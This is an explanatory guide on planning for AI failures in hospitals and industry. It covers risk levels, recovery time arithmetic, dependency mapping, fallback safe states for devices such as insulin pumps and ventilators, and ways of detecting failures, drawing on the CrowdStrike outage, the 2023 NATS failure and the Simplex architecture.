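| Medium | Affect single patients or transactions, though people review all outputs | Decision support where the clinician decides, coding help, supply forecasting | Plans for validation and monitoring |
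| High | Affect several patients, a department or significant sums of money | Automated dose recommendations, triage, automatic denial of insurance claims | Tested fallback |
| Critical | Cause death, serious harm or disruption across the organisation | AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps, diagnosis without a doctor's review, enterprise-wide staffing | Clinical safety case, alarms with escalation instructions |

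If any part of a tool's workflow belongs at a higher level, the whole tool goes there. The guide also offers a method that scores a tool from 0 to 3 on each of five factors: the effect of a wrong output on patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, data sensitivity, and risk of bias. A total of 0–4 is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–15 critical. Where the score and the definitions disagree, the higher level applies.

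Supply forecasting is a hard case for this scheme. Suppose a hospital's forecasting tool automatically orders an antidote that has no substitute. It scores the full three points for patient safety and three more for autonomy, but it handles no patient data, carries little risk of bias and doesn't influence clinical decisions. Its total is therefore 6, which is medium. The guide's list of examples also rates supply forecasting as medium. However, a separate rule in the guide makes a tool critical if its failure could cause severe harm or death, and running out of the antidote could do so. A manager who relies on the list of examples will still rate the tool as medium, a level at which the guide doesn't require a tested fallback. The medium rating fits a forecasting tool whose orders a buyer reviews, so hospitals should rate tools by how they use them rather than by product type.

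The levels measure how severe and widespread the harm could be, but neither they nor the five scores measure how soon it would occur. Enterprise-wide staffing is rated critical because an error can reach every ward. If the staffing tool stops the day after managers publish a four-week rota, though, most shifts are already filled and the main difficulty is covering for sickness. A hospital that restored its systems strictly by level would still repair this tool before an emergency triage tool that patients need within the hour.

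An alert for deteriorating patients is also difficult to place. A clinician decides what to do about each alert, as with medium-level decision support, but the medium level assumes that people review every output, and nobody reviews the patients for whom the tool raised no alert. By that standard, a ward alert belongs at the high level. The levels are still a reasonable way to decide how much testing and oversight a tool needs, but deciding which tools to restore first requires other criteria.

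### Setting the tolerable time

In a business impact analysis, the people who do the work estimate what would happen after an hour, four hours, a day and a week without each function. Clinical or operations managers should then set the maximum tolerable downtime, because engineers know how long a repair takes but not how the wait would affect a patient. The estimates should assume the failure happens at a bad time, such as a night with one radiologist on duty or the week before a public holiday.

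The recovery time objective (RTO) has to cover every stage of recovery:

RTO = time to notice + time to decide + time to repair + time to revalidate

Revalidation takes longer for AI than for most software, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that recovery time objectives (RTOs) may have to be longer as a result. But slow revalidation doesn't extend the time patients can wait, so if repair and revalidation together would exceed the maximum tolerable downtime, a fallback has to take over before that limit. The RTO applies to the function, so an organisation can meet it with either the repaired AI or a fallback that does the job well enough.

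Each function needs another limit for the time it can run with wrong outputs. The clock for this limit starts at the first wrong output, whether or not anyone has noticed. Harm then builds up with use:

Bad decisions = decisions per day × share that are wrong and uncaught × days until someone stops the tool

The time limit for tolerating wrong outputs is often shorter than the limit for an outage, because staff who trust a tool relax their own checks. It can be longer if a wrong output is better than none.

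### Three functions compared

The following hospital and all its figures are invented. It has a sepsis alert, a supply forecaster and an ambient note-taker that writes up consultations from recorded speech.

**Sepsis alert.** Each day the alert flags two patients whom nurses would otherwise have found some hours later, so during an outage one patient is treated late every 12 hours on average. The clinical lead sets the maximum tolerable downtime at four hours. If cases arise at random, an outage of that length has about a 28% chance of delaying treatment for at least one patient. The hospital allows 15 minutes to notice the outage, 15 to decide what to do, 90 to repair the tool and 60 to revalidate it, so the RTO is three hours.

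If the alert keeps running but misses patients, nurses take the lack of an alert as reassurance, and three patients a day are treated late instead of two. To keep the risk at 28%, the limit has to fall to 2 hours 40 minutes. Repair and revalidation take two and a half hours, which leaves ten minutes to notice the fault and decide how to respond. The hospital therefore plans to detect the fault within an hour and have nurses making extra observations 30 minutes later, which gives an RTO of an hour and a half.

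The **ambient note-taker** writes up 600 consultations a day and saves four minutes on each, or 40 hours of clinicians' time. Managers think clinicians could work late for two days before clinics had to cancel appointments, so the limit for an outage is two days. If a faulty update instead put a wrong drug or dose in 2% of notes, or 12 a day, and clinicians caught nine of them on review, three wrong notes would enter the records each day. The hospital has enough staff to recheck one day's notes before another clinician relies on them, so it sets the limit for this kind of fault at one day.

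The **supply forecaster** proposes an order for an antibiotic each day, and a buyer approves it. The hospital uses 100 vials a day, has 300 in stock, and expects deliveries of 100 on each of the next two days. If the tool stops and nobody orders anything, the hospital will run out at the end of day 5. Delivery takes two days, so the buyer has to place an order by the end of day 3.

Now suppose the tool keeps running but proposes ordering 70 vials a day instead of 100, and the buyer approves the orders. The stock falls by 30 vials a day from day 3 and runs out at the end of day 12. A large enough corrective order would still arrive in time if the buyer placed it by the end of day 10.

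| Function | Likely impact level | Limit if unavailable (RTO) | Limit if wrong (RTO) | When staff would now notice wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High | 4 hours (3 hours) | 2 hours 40 minutes (1 hour 30 minutes) | At a weekly review |
| Ambient note-taker | Medium | 2 days (1 day) | 1 day (half a day) | At a monthly audit |
| Supply forecaster | Medium | 3 days (2 days) | 10 days (7 days) | At a monthly stock count |

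The sepsis alert ranks first either way. The note-taker and the forecaster have the same impact level and similar outage limits, but the hospital has to respond ten times sooner to wrong outputs from the note-taker than to wrong outputs from the forecaster.

The last column shows a more serious problem than the ranking does. If the forecaster stops, the buyer sees an error message in the morning and orders by hand, well within the three-day limit. If it forecasts too little, the hospital has more than three times as long to react, but it may not count its stock until the shelf has been empty for two weeks. With the sepsis alert, as many as 21 patients could be treated late before the weekly review. None of the three tools would stay within its limit for wrong outputs, so this hospital should pay for better monitoring before faster repairs.

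### Tracing what each function depends on

These limits treat each function as if it failed alone, but functions that share a component can fail together. To find shared components, staff can trace one output, such as an alert on a nurse's phone, back through everything it depends on. That includes the data feed, the model, the computer that runs the model, the network, the login service and the phone.

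Part of this chain lies outside the organisation, so the hospital has to ask its suppliers about their suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends requesting an "AI bill of materials", which lists a product's AI features, the models it depends on and the outside services it uses. Hospitals should also ask which cloud region, or group of data centres, hosts each tool, because two unrelated suppliers may use the same one. If a model provider permanently withdraws a model that a supplier relies on, the supplier may have to switch to another at short notice, and the hospital will have to revalidate the tool.

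For the same invented hospital, the map might look like this:

| Component | Sepsis alert | Ambient note-taker | Supply forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Record-system company | Start-up | Logistics software company |
| Model provider | Record-system company | Outside language-model company | Logistics software company |
| Hosting | Hospital's own servers | Cloud region A | Cloud region A |
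| Network | Hospital network | Hospital network and internet | Hospital network and internet |
| Login | Hospital login service | Hospital login service | Hospital login service |
| Fallback | Observations charted in the record system | Notes typed into the record system | Last week's orders, on a shared drive |

The note-taker and the forecaster come from different companies, but a fault in cloud region A would stop both. The login service is a worse weakness, because the record system and the shared drive also need it. If it fails, the hospital loses access to all three tools and all three fallbacks at once, which is called a common-mode failure. A shared component should therefore take the shortest limit of any function that relies on it. Because of the sepsis alert, the hospital has to restore the login service, or have a way round it, within four hours, though the IT department might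 otherwise have let it wait until the next day.

Hospitals discover some dependencies only in an emergency. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review, describes a ransomware attack on the general hospital in Dax, France. The hospital lost the digital records that showed which surgical instruments were sterile, and had to cancel operations. The review also collected social media posts in which staff at other hospitals described failures of networked laboratory fridges, door locks and the pneumatic tubes that carry specimens. None of these was an AI failure, but an AI tool that reads laboratory results would have nothing to read if the specimens never reached the laboratory.

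### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest recent example of a hidden shared component was CrowdStrike's Falcon security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each affected machine by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the outage's effect on American hospitals that use Epic, the leading record system. They were already scanning hospitals' public internet addresses every three hours to watch for ransomware attacks. Every two and a half hours they also tested the interfaces that outside apps use to fetch patient records. They counted a disruption when an interface stopped responding, or when the number of responding addresses differed from its two-week baseline by at least two standard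 deviations.

The team detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Address scans alone detected 460 of these, interface tests alone detected 206, and both methods detected the other 93. The team then examined 1,098 disrupted services by hand. It classed 239 as patient-facing, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies, and 169 as operational, such as staff scheduling. Another 58 supported research, and 631 were unrelated to care or could not be identified.

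The median outage of the record interfaces lasted 5.1 hours, longer than the hypothetical hospital could go without its sepsis alert. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, about 58% recovered within six hours and 8% took more than 48. The paper describes these percentages as shares of services, but they fit only the number of hospitals.

Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reported that CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". The company objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether they ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed or were really down. The objection is fair for any single hospital, and Tully and colleagues acknowledge that a silent address doesn't prove that staff had lost a system. But the number of interface outages jumped from an average of 6 a day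 to 128 on the day of the update, then fell back to about 10, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The address scans are weaker evidence. A threshold of two standard deviations will flag some hospitals without an outage on any day, and the paper compares the day of the update with ordinary days only for the interfaces, so the figure of 759 is best read as a rough estimate.

The study did not count AI tools separately, and its scans could not easily detect services hosted in the cloud, where many AI tools run. The study is still useful for dependency mapping, because an AI supplier's bill of materials would not normally list the security software on a hospital's own computers. The disrupted services also included networked printers and staff scheduling systems, which a hospital's fallback might depend on. A dependency map should therefore cover the software that runs on every machine, including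 those staff would use if the AI stopped.

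## Choosing the state an AI system falls back to

Once an organisation knows how long it can manage without an AI function, it has to decide what the system will do immediately after a failure. Engineers usually choose this safe state from six options.

| Safe state | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The task can wait | The task keeps a patient alive or protects goods |
| Hold the last setting | Conditions change slowly and the hold has a time limit | The last setting was already wrong |
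| Revert to a fixed rule or preset | Almost everyone can tolerate a standard setting for a while | The preset is out of date or doesn't suit this patient |
| Run with reduced functions | Staff can isolate the faulty part | Staff assume the missing functions still work |
| Hand over to a person | Someone trained is nearby, with enough time and information | The person is busy, out of practice or too late |
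| Switch to an independent second system | The task cannot wait for a person | The same fault disables both systems |

### Why stopping suits a note-taker but not a ventilator

An AI note-taker can safely stop when it fails, because the clinician can type the note and the patient's treatment doesn't depend on the tool from minute to minute. The tool should make it obvious that it has stopped, and it should not file a half-finished note that a colleague could mistake for a complete one.

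Patients who cannot breathe for themselves can suffer brain damage within minutes if their ventilator stops. If an AI that fine-tunes the breaths fails, the ventilator should therefore keep delivering them at a fixed setting. Stopping can still be right if the ventilator itself becomes dangerous. *The novel Mechanical Ventilator Milano for the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a non-AI ventilator with supervisor software that monitors the main controller. If the pressure stays above the maximum for a set time, the supervisor switches off ventilation and moves the valves to a safe position. This protects the lungs, but staff then have to ventilate the patient by other means almost at once.

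For some treatments, a wrong dose is more dangerous than none. An overdose from a pump that delivers opioid painkillers can stop a patient's breathing, while an interruption leaves the patient in pain. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design in which supervisor software stops such a pump when a blood-oxygen sensor shows signs of an overdose. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a nerve stimulator that cuts its own power if the voltage or current exceeds a limit. The cut-off doesn't go through the device's microcontroller, so it should work even if the software has frozen.

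Holding the last setting is safest for short gaps. *PQ-Neurolink* proposes a communication system for brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain signals. If updates stop arriving, a robotic limb may stop or hold its last command, but a device that delivers electrical stimulation should switch the stimulation off. The device enters this safe state after three missed updates in a row, rather than one, because wireless links often lose a single update. This limits operation on old data to between 60 and 120 milliseconds, plus the time the device needs to shut down. A failed security check triggers the safe state immediately.

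A system that hands over to a person still has to do something until that person takes control, so engineers can arrange several fallback states in sequence. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms* describes a network design in which a supervisor regularly sends each medical device a list of future operating modes. If the next list doesn't arrive, the device works through the modes it already has and then enters its fail-safe mode. With three modes of ten seconds each, for example, it could keep operating through about half a minute of network failure.

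### The standards for closed-loop devices

Closed-loop devices have the most developed rules on safe states. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current edition of the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, sets requirements for how makers design and test the controllers in these devices, including controllers that use neural networks. According to its introduction, classical methods of checking software may not be enough to keep the risks acceptable in all clinical conditions.

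The standard applies only when the feedback comes from a patient. It would cover an incubator that adjusts its heater according to a baby's skin temperature, but not one that only keeps the air at a set temperature.

Makers must specify the device's fallback modes, analyse disturbances that could disrupt the controller, and test the controller and the complete system. Under the 2020 amendment, IEC also requires the device to display and log the target value, the controller's output, the patient's measured value and any other patient measurement the controller uses. Makers decide how detailed the log is and how long it runs, based on the hazards they have identified.

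The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that makers follow the standard or an equivalent method. It uses the standard's definition of a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault, so the term refers to a safe state rather than a fallback.

The FDA recommends that makers:

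- design the device to detect unsafe conditions and respond to them
- make sure the fallback mode doesn't get in the way of a user who wants to take over
- allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls
- limit the dose, the total delivered over time and the speed at which the dose can change
- log every change of mode and every time a clinician intervenes
- test whether users can actually do what the fallback mode requires of them

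The guidance doesn't prescribe one safe state for all devices, because the right response depends on the patients, the setting and how staff work. It recommends that makers describe the model, its training and its data, but gives no other specific advice on machine-learning design. Makers of devices that use machine learning should discuss their designs and test plans with the agency.

### Automated insulin delivery, step by step

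An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control algorithm, which may use machine learning. The sensor typically takes a reading every few minutes, and the algorithm raises or lowers the insulin rate in response.

**Leaving automatic mode.** An automated insulin system can no longer control glucose safely if the sensor comes loose, the readings become implausible, the connection drops or the pump develops a fault. A less obvious sign of trouble is that the pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without lowering glucose, and the FDA wants the device to alert the user then too.

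The FDA gives the general example of a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor, notifies the user and continues at a predetermined rate. In an insulin pump, that rate would normally be the background rate programmed for the patient.

A hypothetical case shows why the pump shouldn't simply hold its last setting. A patient's preset rate is 0.8 units of insulin an hour, but after a late meal the algorithm has raised it to 2.4. The sensor fails at 2 am. Holding the higher rate for 20 minutes would give the patient about half a unit more than the preset rate would. Holding it until 8 am would give 9.6 extra units, enough to cause a dangerous drop in glucose. The patient could also get too little insulin. If the algorithm had paused delivery because glucose was falling, a pump that held that setting would deliver none all night.

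Even the preset rate of 0.8 units an hour may be too much for a while if the sensor fails while glucose is falling. The FDA suggests that limits on the total dose should count the drug that the body has not yet responded to. A device could use that amount to delay or reduce the preset rate.

A closed-loop device can also hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose an infection doubles the patient's need for insulin. The algorithm doubles the dose, glucose looks normal and no alarm sounds. If the sensor then fails, the preset delivers only half of what the patient now needs. The FDA recommends showing current and past doses because a rising dose may be the only visible sign of the illness.

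**What the user learns, and how soon.** The device should show that it has left automatic mode, why it did so, what it is delivering now and how to fix the problem. To take over safely, the user also needs the amount already delivered and the recent history of measurements. The guidance doesn't set a number of minutes for the alert, but makers should consider how long users need to prevent a hazard. The latest safe time for an alert is therefore:

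Latest alert = time until the preset could cause harm − time the user needs to respond

If the preset could cause low glucose after 90 minutes, and a sleeping patient needs 30 minutes to wake, check and eat, the alarm has to sound within an hour.

When a device returns to automatic mode, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. If a patient injected four units of insulin by hand and the algorithm had no record of it, the pump could deliver the same correction again.

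The guidance gives no figure for how often devices leave automatic mode and sets no maximum, but a hospital could work out its own rate from the logs the guidance recommends. The rate affects whether the fallback is practical. If 20 patients use closed-loop devices, each device leaves automatic mode once every two days, and a nurse spends 15 minutes on each case, the work takes two and a half hours a day. But if a network fault affects all 20 devices at once, two nurses will need two and a half hours to see everyone. The preset then has to stay safe for that long, even though a nurse can usually come within minutes.

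If a manufacturer builds a closed-loop device around an existing product, such as a blood pressure monitor, the FDA recommends checking that product's recalls and adverse event reports. A monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse, who can question an odd reading, may not be accurate enough for a pump that acts on every reading.

### Keeping safety functions separate from the AI

In operational technology, engineers usually put safety functions in separate equipment. An AI system might set the speed of a warehouse conveyor, while a light beam and a simple relay cut the motor's power if someone reaches into the machinery. The relay should work whatever the AI is doing. Engineers can also test a relay much more thoroughly than a learned model, and they don't have to repeat all the tests whenever the supplier updates the AI.

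Speed is another reason for the separation. If the belt moves at two metres a second and an AI system takes half a second to recognise a hand, the belt travels a metre before the stop command. With a relay that acts in a twentieth of a second, it travels ten centimetres. CISA and its partner agencies warn in their 2025 principles that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment. If AI controls that equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

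The agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions also has a technical basis. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. An engineer cannot rely on a safety function that might respond differently to the same event. The models can also produce plausible but false information.

The agencies ask operators to treat AI as a source of new failure states and add those states to their existing safety procedures. They also ask operators to maintain a known good condition they can restore the equipment to. If AI changes the control logic, the agencies advise operators to use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person into the decision.

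The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI but does not give it standing access to the network. This makes it easier to choose a safe state. An AI system that only reads data and recommends maintenance can stop without affecting the machine it monitors, and technicians can return to a fixed maintenance schedule. If the AI can change the machine's settings, the plan also has to specify what happens to the last setting it applied.

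According to the same document, some modern industrial controllers already run small predictive models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state, so separation is not absolute in practice. An operator who buys such a controller should ask what keeps the equipment safe if the model fails.

### The air traffic control failure of August 2023

UK air traffic control suffered a common-mode failure on 28 August 2023. The main and backup systems that process flight plans for UK airspace, neither of which was AI, both shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving the same flight plan. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a panel's report for the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, found that both systems had shut down as designed.

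The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched it for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose the code DVL, for Deauville in France, but in the airline's plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The main system disconnected itself to keep apparently corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and also disconnected itself.

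The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup existed mainly to cover hardware failures. NATS, the company that runs the service, had specified how the software should handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. The software processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of codes and routes came up.

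| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down; staff start entering flight data by hand |
| 08:59 | An engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | A specialist engineer on call reaches the site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The four-hour store of flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | Engineers hold a call with the supplier |
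| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting the systems could not solve the problem, because the faulty plan was still first in the queue. Each time engineers restored the connection, the queue sent the plan again and the software shut down. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing from NATS, but the engineers did not call the company until more than four hours after the failure.

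The shutdown protected safety, and the CAA review found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. But the manual fallback was far too small to keep flights running. Staff had seven terminals and could enter about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with about 800 on the automatic system at busy times. They used most of that capacity to update plans for aircraft already in the air. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* reported the interim finding that 300,000 people had cancelled flights, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays.

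NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, to handle 80% of the normal load by hand. NATS also thought that so much manual entry would cause an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that a manual fallback on that scale was not justified, but asked NATS to look at smaller improvements. Even if the extra staff prevented all of the losses, they would pay for themselves only if a failure of this size happened at least once every seven to nine years.

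The designers could also have made the software set the faulty plan aside and continue with the rest. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, argued against this because later messages can update earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt the others, and because the software could not tell whether the fault affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft accepted, with hindsight, that once a plan had stopped the main system, the design should have prevented that plan from reaching the backup. After the failure, NATS added filters to catch the same combination before it reached the software.

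### How shared faults weaken a backup

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose each of two systems fails on 1% of days. If their failures are completely independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Now suppose one failure in ten has a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail on a given day becomes:

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.108%

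That is about once every two and a half years. Nearly all of these double failures come from the shared cause, so adding a third identical system would barely reduce how often they happen.

A second copy of the same AI model protects against a broken server, but not against an input that the model handles badly. Another company's product may not protect against that either, because it may run on the same underlying model. Even a simple rule can share a weakness with the AI it replaces. If the Toronto hospital had used a scoring rule as the backup for CHARTwatch, unconverted troponin values could have caused errors in both. A rule based only on pulse, breathing and blood pressure would have avoided that fault.

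Using different software for the backup reduces the risk but costs more to develop and check. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither it nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that did so for flight plans. Few hospitals can afford a second AI product for every function. A simple rule that uses its own data, or a nurse with a thermometer and a blood pressure cuff, is often a more independent backup.

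### A procedure for choosing the safe state

1. Estimate how soon harm would begin if the system stopped. If staff could take over before then, let it stop.
2. Otherwise, compare holding the last setting with using a preset. Assume that the last setting may have been wrong.
3. Work out how long the chosen state stays safe, and make sure that a person or second system can take over within that time.
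4. List the data, software, power and network connections that the safe state shares with the AI, and separate any that could disable both.
5. Limit what the AI can do in normal use, so that the safe state will still work wherever the AI leaves off.

An AI system might adjust the oxygen level for an adult on a ventilator, using a sensor on the patient's finger. The figures in this example are invented. If the AI fails, the ventilator can't stop, because harm would begin within minutes. Holding the last setting is risky too, since a slipping sensor may have given falsely high readings and led the AI to cut the oxygen to 30%. The doctor therefore chooses a preset of 60%, and when the AI fails the ventilator uses the preset or the last setting, whichever is higher. Most adults can tolerate some extra oxygen for the five minutes a nurse needs to arrive. The nurse then checks the patient with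 a different sensor, because the first may have caused the failure. A premature baby would need a different rule, because too much oxygen can damage a baby's eyes.

The warehouse example is a cold store for vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8°C. An AI system saves money by cooling the store when electricity is cheap and letting it warm to 7°C when electricity is expensive. If cooling stops, the store warms by half a degree an hour, so it could pass the limit in two hours, while the on-call engineer needs three to get there. Holding the AI's last setting could leave the cooling on full and freeze the vaccines. The store therefore falls back to an ordinary thermostat set to 5°C, with its own temperature probe so that one faulty probe can't affect both systems. The thermostat can't keep the store cold if the cooling unit breaks down, so the warehouse also prevents the AI from letting the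 store warm above 6°C. From there the store takes four hours to reach 8°C, which gives the engineer an hour after arriving to repair the unit or move the stock.

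## Detecting failure and triggering the fallback

A safe state is useful only if something detects the failure and triggers the safe state before harm occurs. The simplest detectors respond within seconds, but only when a system has stopped. The detectors that are hardest to run can identify a drop in accuracy while a system is still working, but they may take weeks.

| Detector | Catches | Typical delay | Misses |
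|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or timeout | Crashes, frozen software, lost connections | Milliseconds to minutes | Wrong outputs that arrive on time |
| Input check | Missing, old or wrongly scaled data | Minutes to hours | Plausible but incorrect data |
| Output limit | Dangerous or impossible outputs | None; it acts before the output takes effect | Wrong outputs inside the limit |
| Comparison with a simple rule | Large disagreements | None once both results are in | Cases that both get wrong |
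| Drift statistics | Changes in inputs, scores or alert rates | Days to weeks | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Outcome audit | Actual loss of accuracy | Days to months | Rare errors outside the sample |

### Checks that work within minutes

A heartbeat is a short signal that a system sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the system sends one every minute and a monitor raises an alarm after three are missed, the monitor will detect a crash within about three minutes. The signal should come from the last step in the chain, because a server can keep sending heartbeats after the model has stopped producing scores. A hospital could run an invented patient's data through its sepsis model every ten minutes and check that the expected score reaches the ward's screen.

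Input checks compare incoming data with what the model normally receives. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, lists signals that a hospital can measure immediately, including missing values, delayed timestamps and variables that have dropped out of the feed. Checking troponin results against their usual range would probably have caught the change of scale at the Toronto hospital on the first day, even if nobody had told the AI team about the new test.

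Output limits block an action even if the model recommends it. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule-based limit for a learned insulin controller. If glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the rule blocks further insulin and calls for a small rescue meal. It also accounts for insulin still active in the body. But the rule reacts only to current readings, so the patient's glucose is already low by the time it blocks the next dose.

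Staff can also run a simple rule alongside the AI and compare the results. A hospital might score every patient on pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and count how often the score disagrees with the sepsis model. One disagreement is weak evidence of a fault, because the hospital bought the AI to find patients the rule would miss. If the two normally disagree about 5 patients in 100 and the figure rises to 15, somebody should investigate.

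### Drift statistics and outcome audits

The best way to tell whether a model still works is to check its predictions against what happened to patients, but hospitals often have to wait for those outcomes. According to *Validation is not enough*, a confirmed sepsis diagnosis typically takes days to weeks because it depends on billing codes or a review of the patient's chart. Hospitals know about transfers to intensive care sooner, but those depend partly on hospital policy.

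In the meantime, staff can watch for drift indirectly. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends tracking the spread of predicted risks, the model's confidence and the statistics of its inputs. It also recommends tracking them separately for different patient groups, because a stable total can hide opposite changes. For example, if alerts fall from 10 to 4 on one ward and rise from 10 to 16 on another, the total stays at 20.

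Slow drift can be almost invisible in daily work. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, built on intensive-care data from 2008–2010, on patients admitted in 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than before. In a unit that admits 25 patients a week, that is one extra missed case every four weeks.

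An outcome audit can find errors if somebody looks for them. When AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses its usual way of spotting disagreements between the two. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the images the AI called normal.

The audit also has to count only useful predictions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* notes that the Epic Sepsis Model's reported performance fell from 87% to 53% when researchers restricted the data to the period before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Counting later predictions would give the model credit for patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis.

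Staff often notice problems before they show up in any statistics. Joyce and colleagues recommend a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for reporting odd outputs, and an AI flag in the hospital's ordinary incident reports. Patients and relatives usually report many safety problems, but they rarely know that an AI tool was involved. But informal reports are a poor substitute for regular checks, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* warns that radiology departments often rely on them.

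### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001 for systems that control physical equipment. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller runs the equipment until the monitor detects that the equipment is approaching a limit, and then the simple controller takes over.

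The Simplex design suits AI because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that it is hard to build a verifiable AI controller for a complex system. The backup can also be much less capable than the AI, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). For example, a warehouse truck's backup might only be able to brake.

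*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a pendulum that a small neural network balanced upright. Every two milliseconds, a monitor used the pendulum's angles and speeds to calculate an instability index, with zero meaning perfect balance. When the index reached one, the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover, the monitor switched to that controller. It returned control to the neural network only when the index had fallen below 0.1, because rapid switching could itself make the pendulum unstable. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched in time and the simple controller restored balance.

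The monitor also switched to the fallback if the neural network's output was late. The slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor checked the pendulum's current position but did not predict the next one, so a single bad command could in theory push the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that it never happened in their experiments.

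A cautious monitor can make the equipment almost useless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a self-driving car whose AI failed to see a stationary obstacle. The AI alone hit the obstacle in all ten runs. An earlier Simplex design added a laser-based monitor that used fixed geometric rules, and the car stopped safely every time. But when the obstacle was safely beside the car's lane, the same monitor braked so readily that the car finished its route in one run out of ten.

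The team's new design finished seven of the ten, still without a collision. Its monitor uses the AI's lane markings to judge whether an obstacle is in the way. Safety standards normally forbid monitors from relying on unverified AI, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor can keep its original guarantee if the AI output it uses is independent of the function it is checking. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither uses the other's result. A data-cleaning step that feeds the obstacle detector would not meet this condition, because one fault there could cause errors in both the AI and its monitor.

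The new design gives up some protection. If the AI misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane at the same time, the monitor may ignore an obstacle that the older design would have braked for. The guarantee never covered two simultaneous faults, and the researchers accept the loss in return for fewer needless stops. Their simulation also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles, which may be unrealistic in a busy warehouse.

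*GURU* (2026) extends Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, with rules for when verified software should replace them. All these designs need a measurable limit and a backup that can keep the system within it. An insulin pump or a truck can have both, but a sepsis alert has no equivalent of the pendulum's instability index, so hospitals have to rely more on drift statistics, audits and people.

### The time budget

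Whatever the detector, the fallback has to take over before the harm occurs:

Detection + decision + switchover < time until harm

Suppose a fast system, such as a driverless warehouse truck, is travelling at 2 metres a second. Its AI fails to detect a pallet, but a simple laser detector can reliably detect it from 3 metres away. The truck needs 1 metre to brake, which leaves 2 metres, or one second, to detect the pallet and start braking. The laser scans twice a second, as in Bansal and colleagues' simulation, so detection can take half a second. If the decision and the switch to braking take a tenth of a second each, the total is 0.7 seconds and the truck stops 60 centimetres short of the pallet.

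At 3 metres a second, the same truck would need 2.25 metres to brake. That leaves a quarter of a second before it must start braking, which is too short, so it would hit the pallet. Its highest safe speed is about 2.3 metres a second, or about 2.9 with ten scans a second instead of two.

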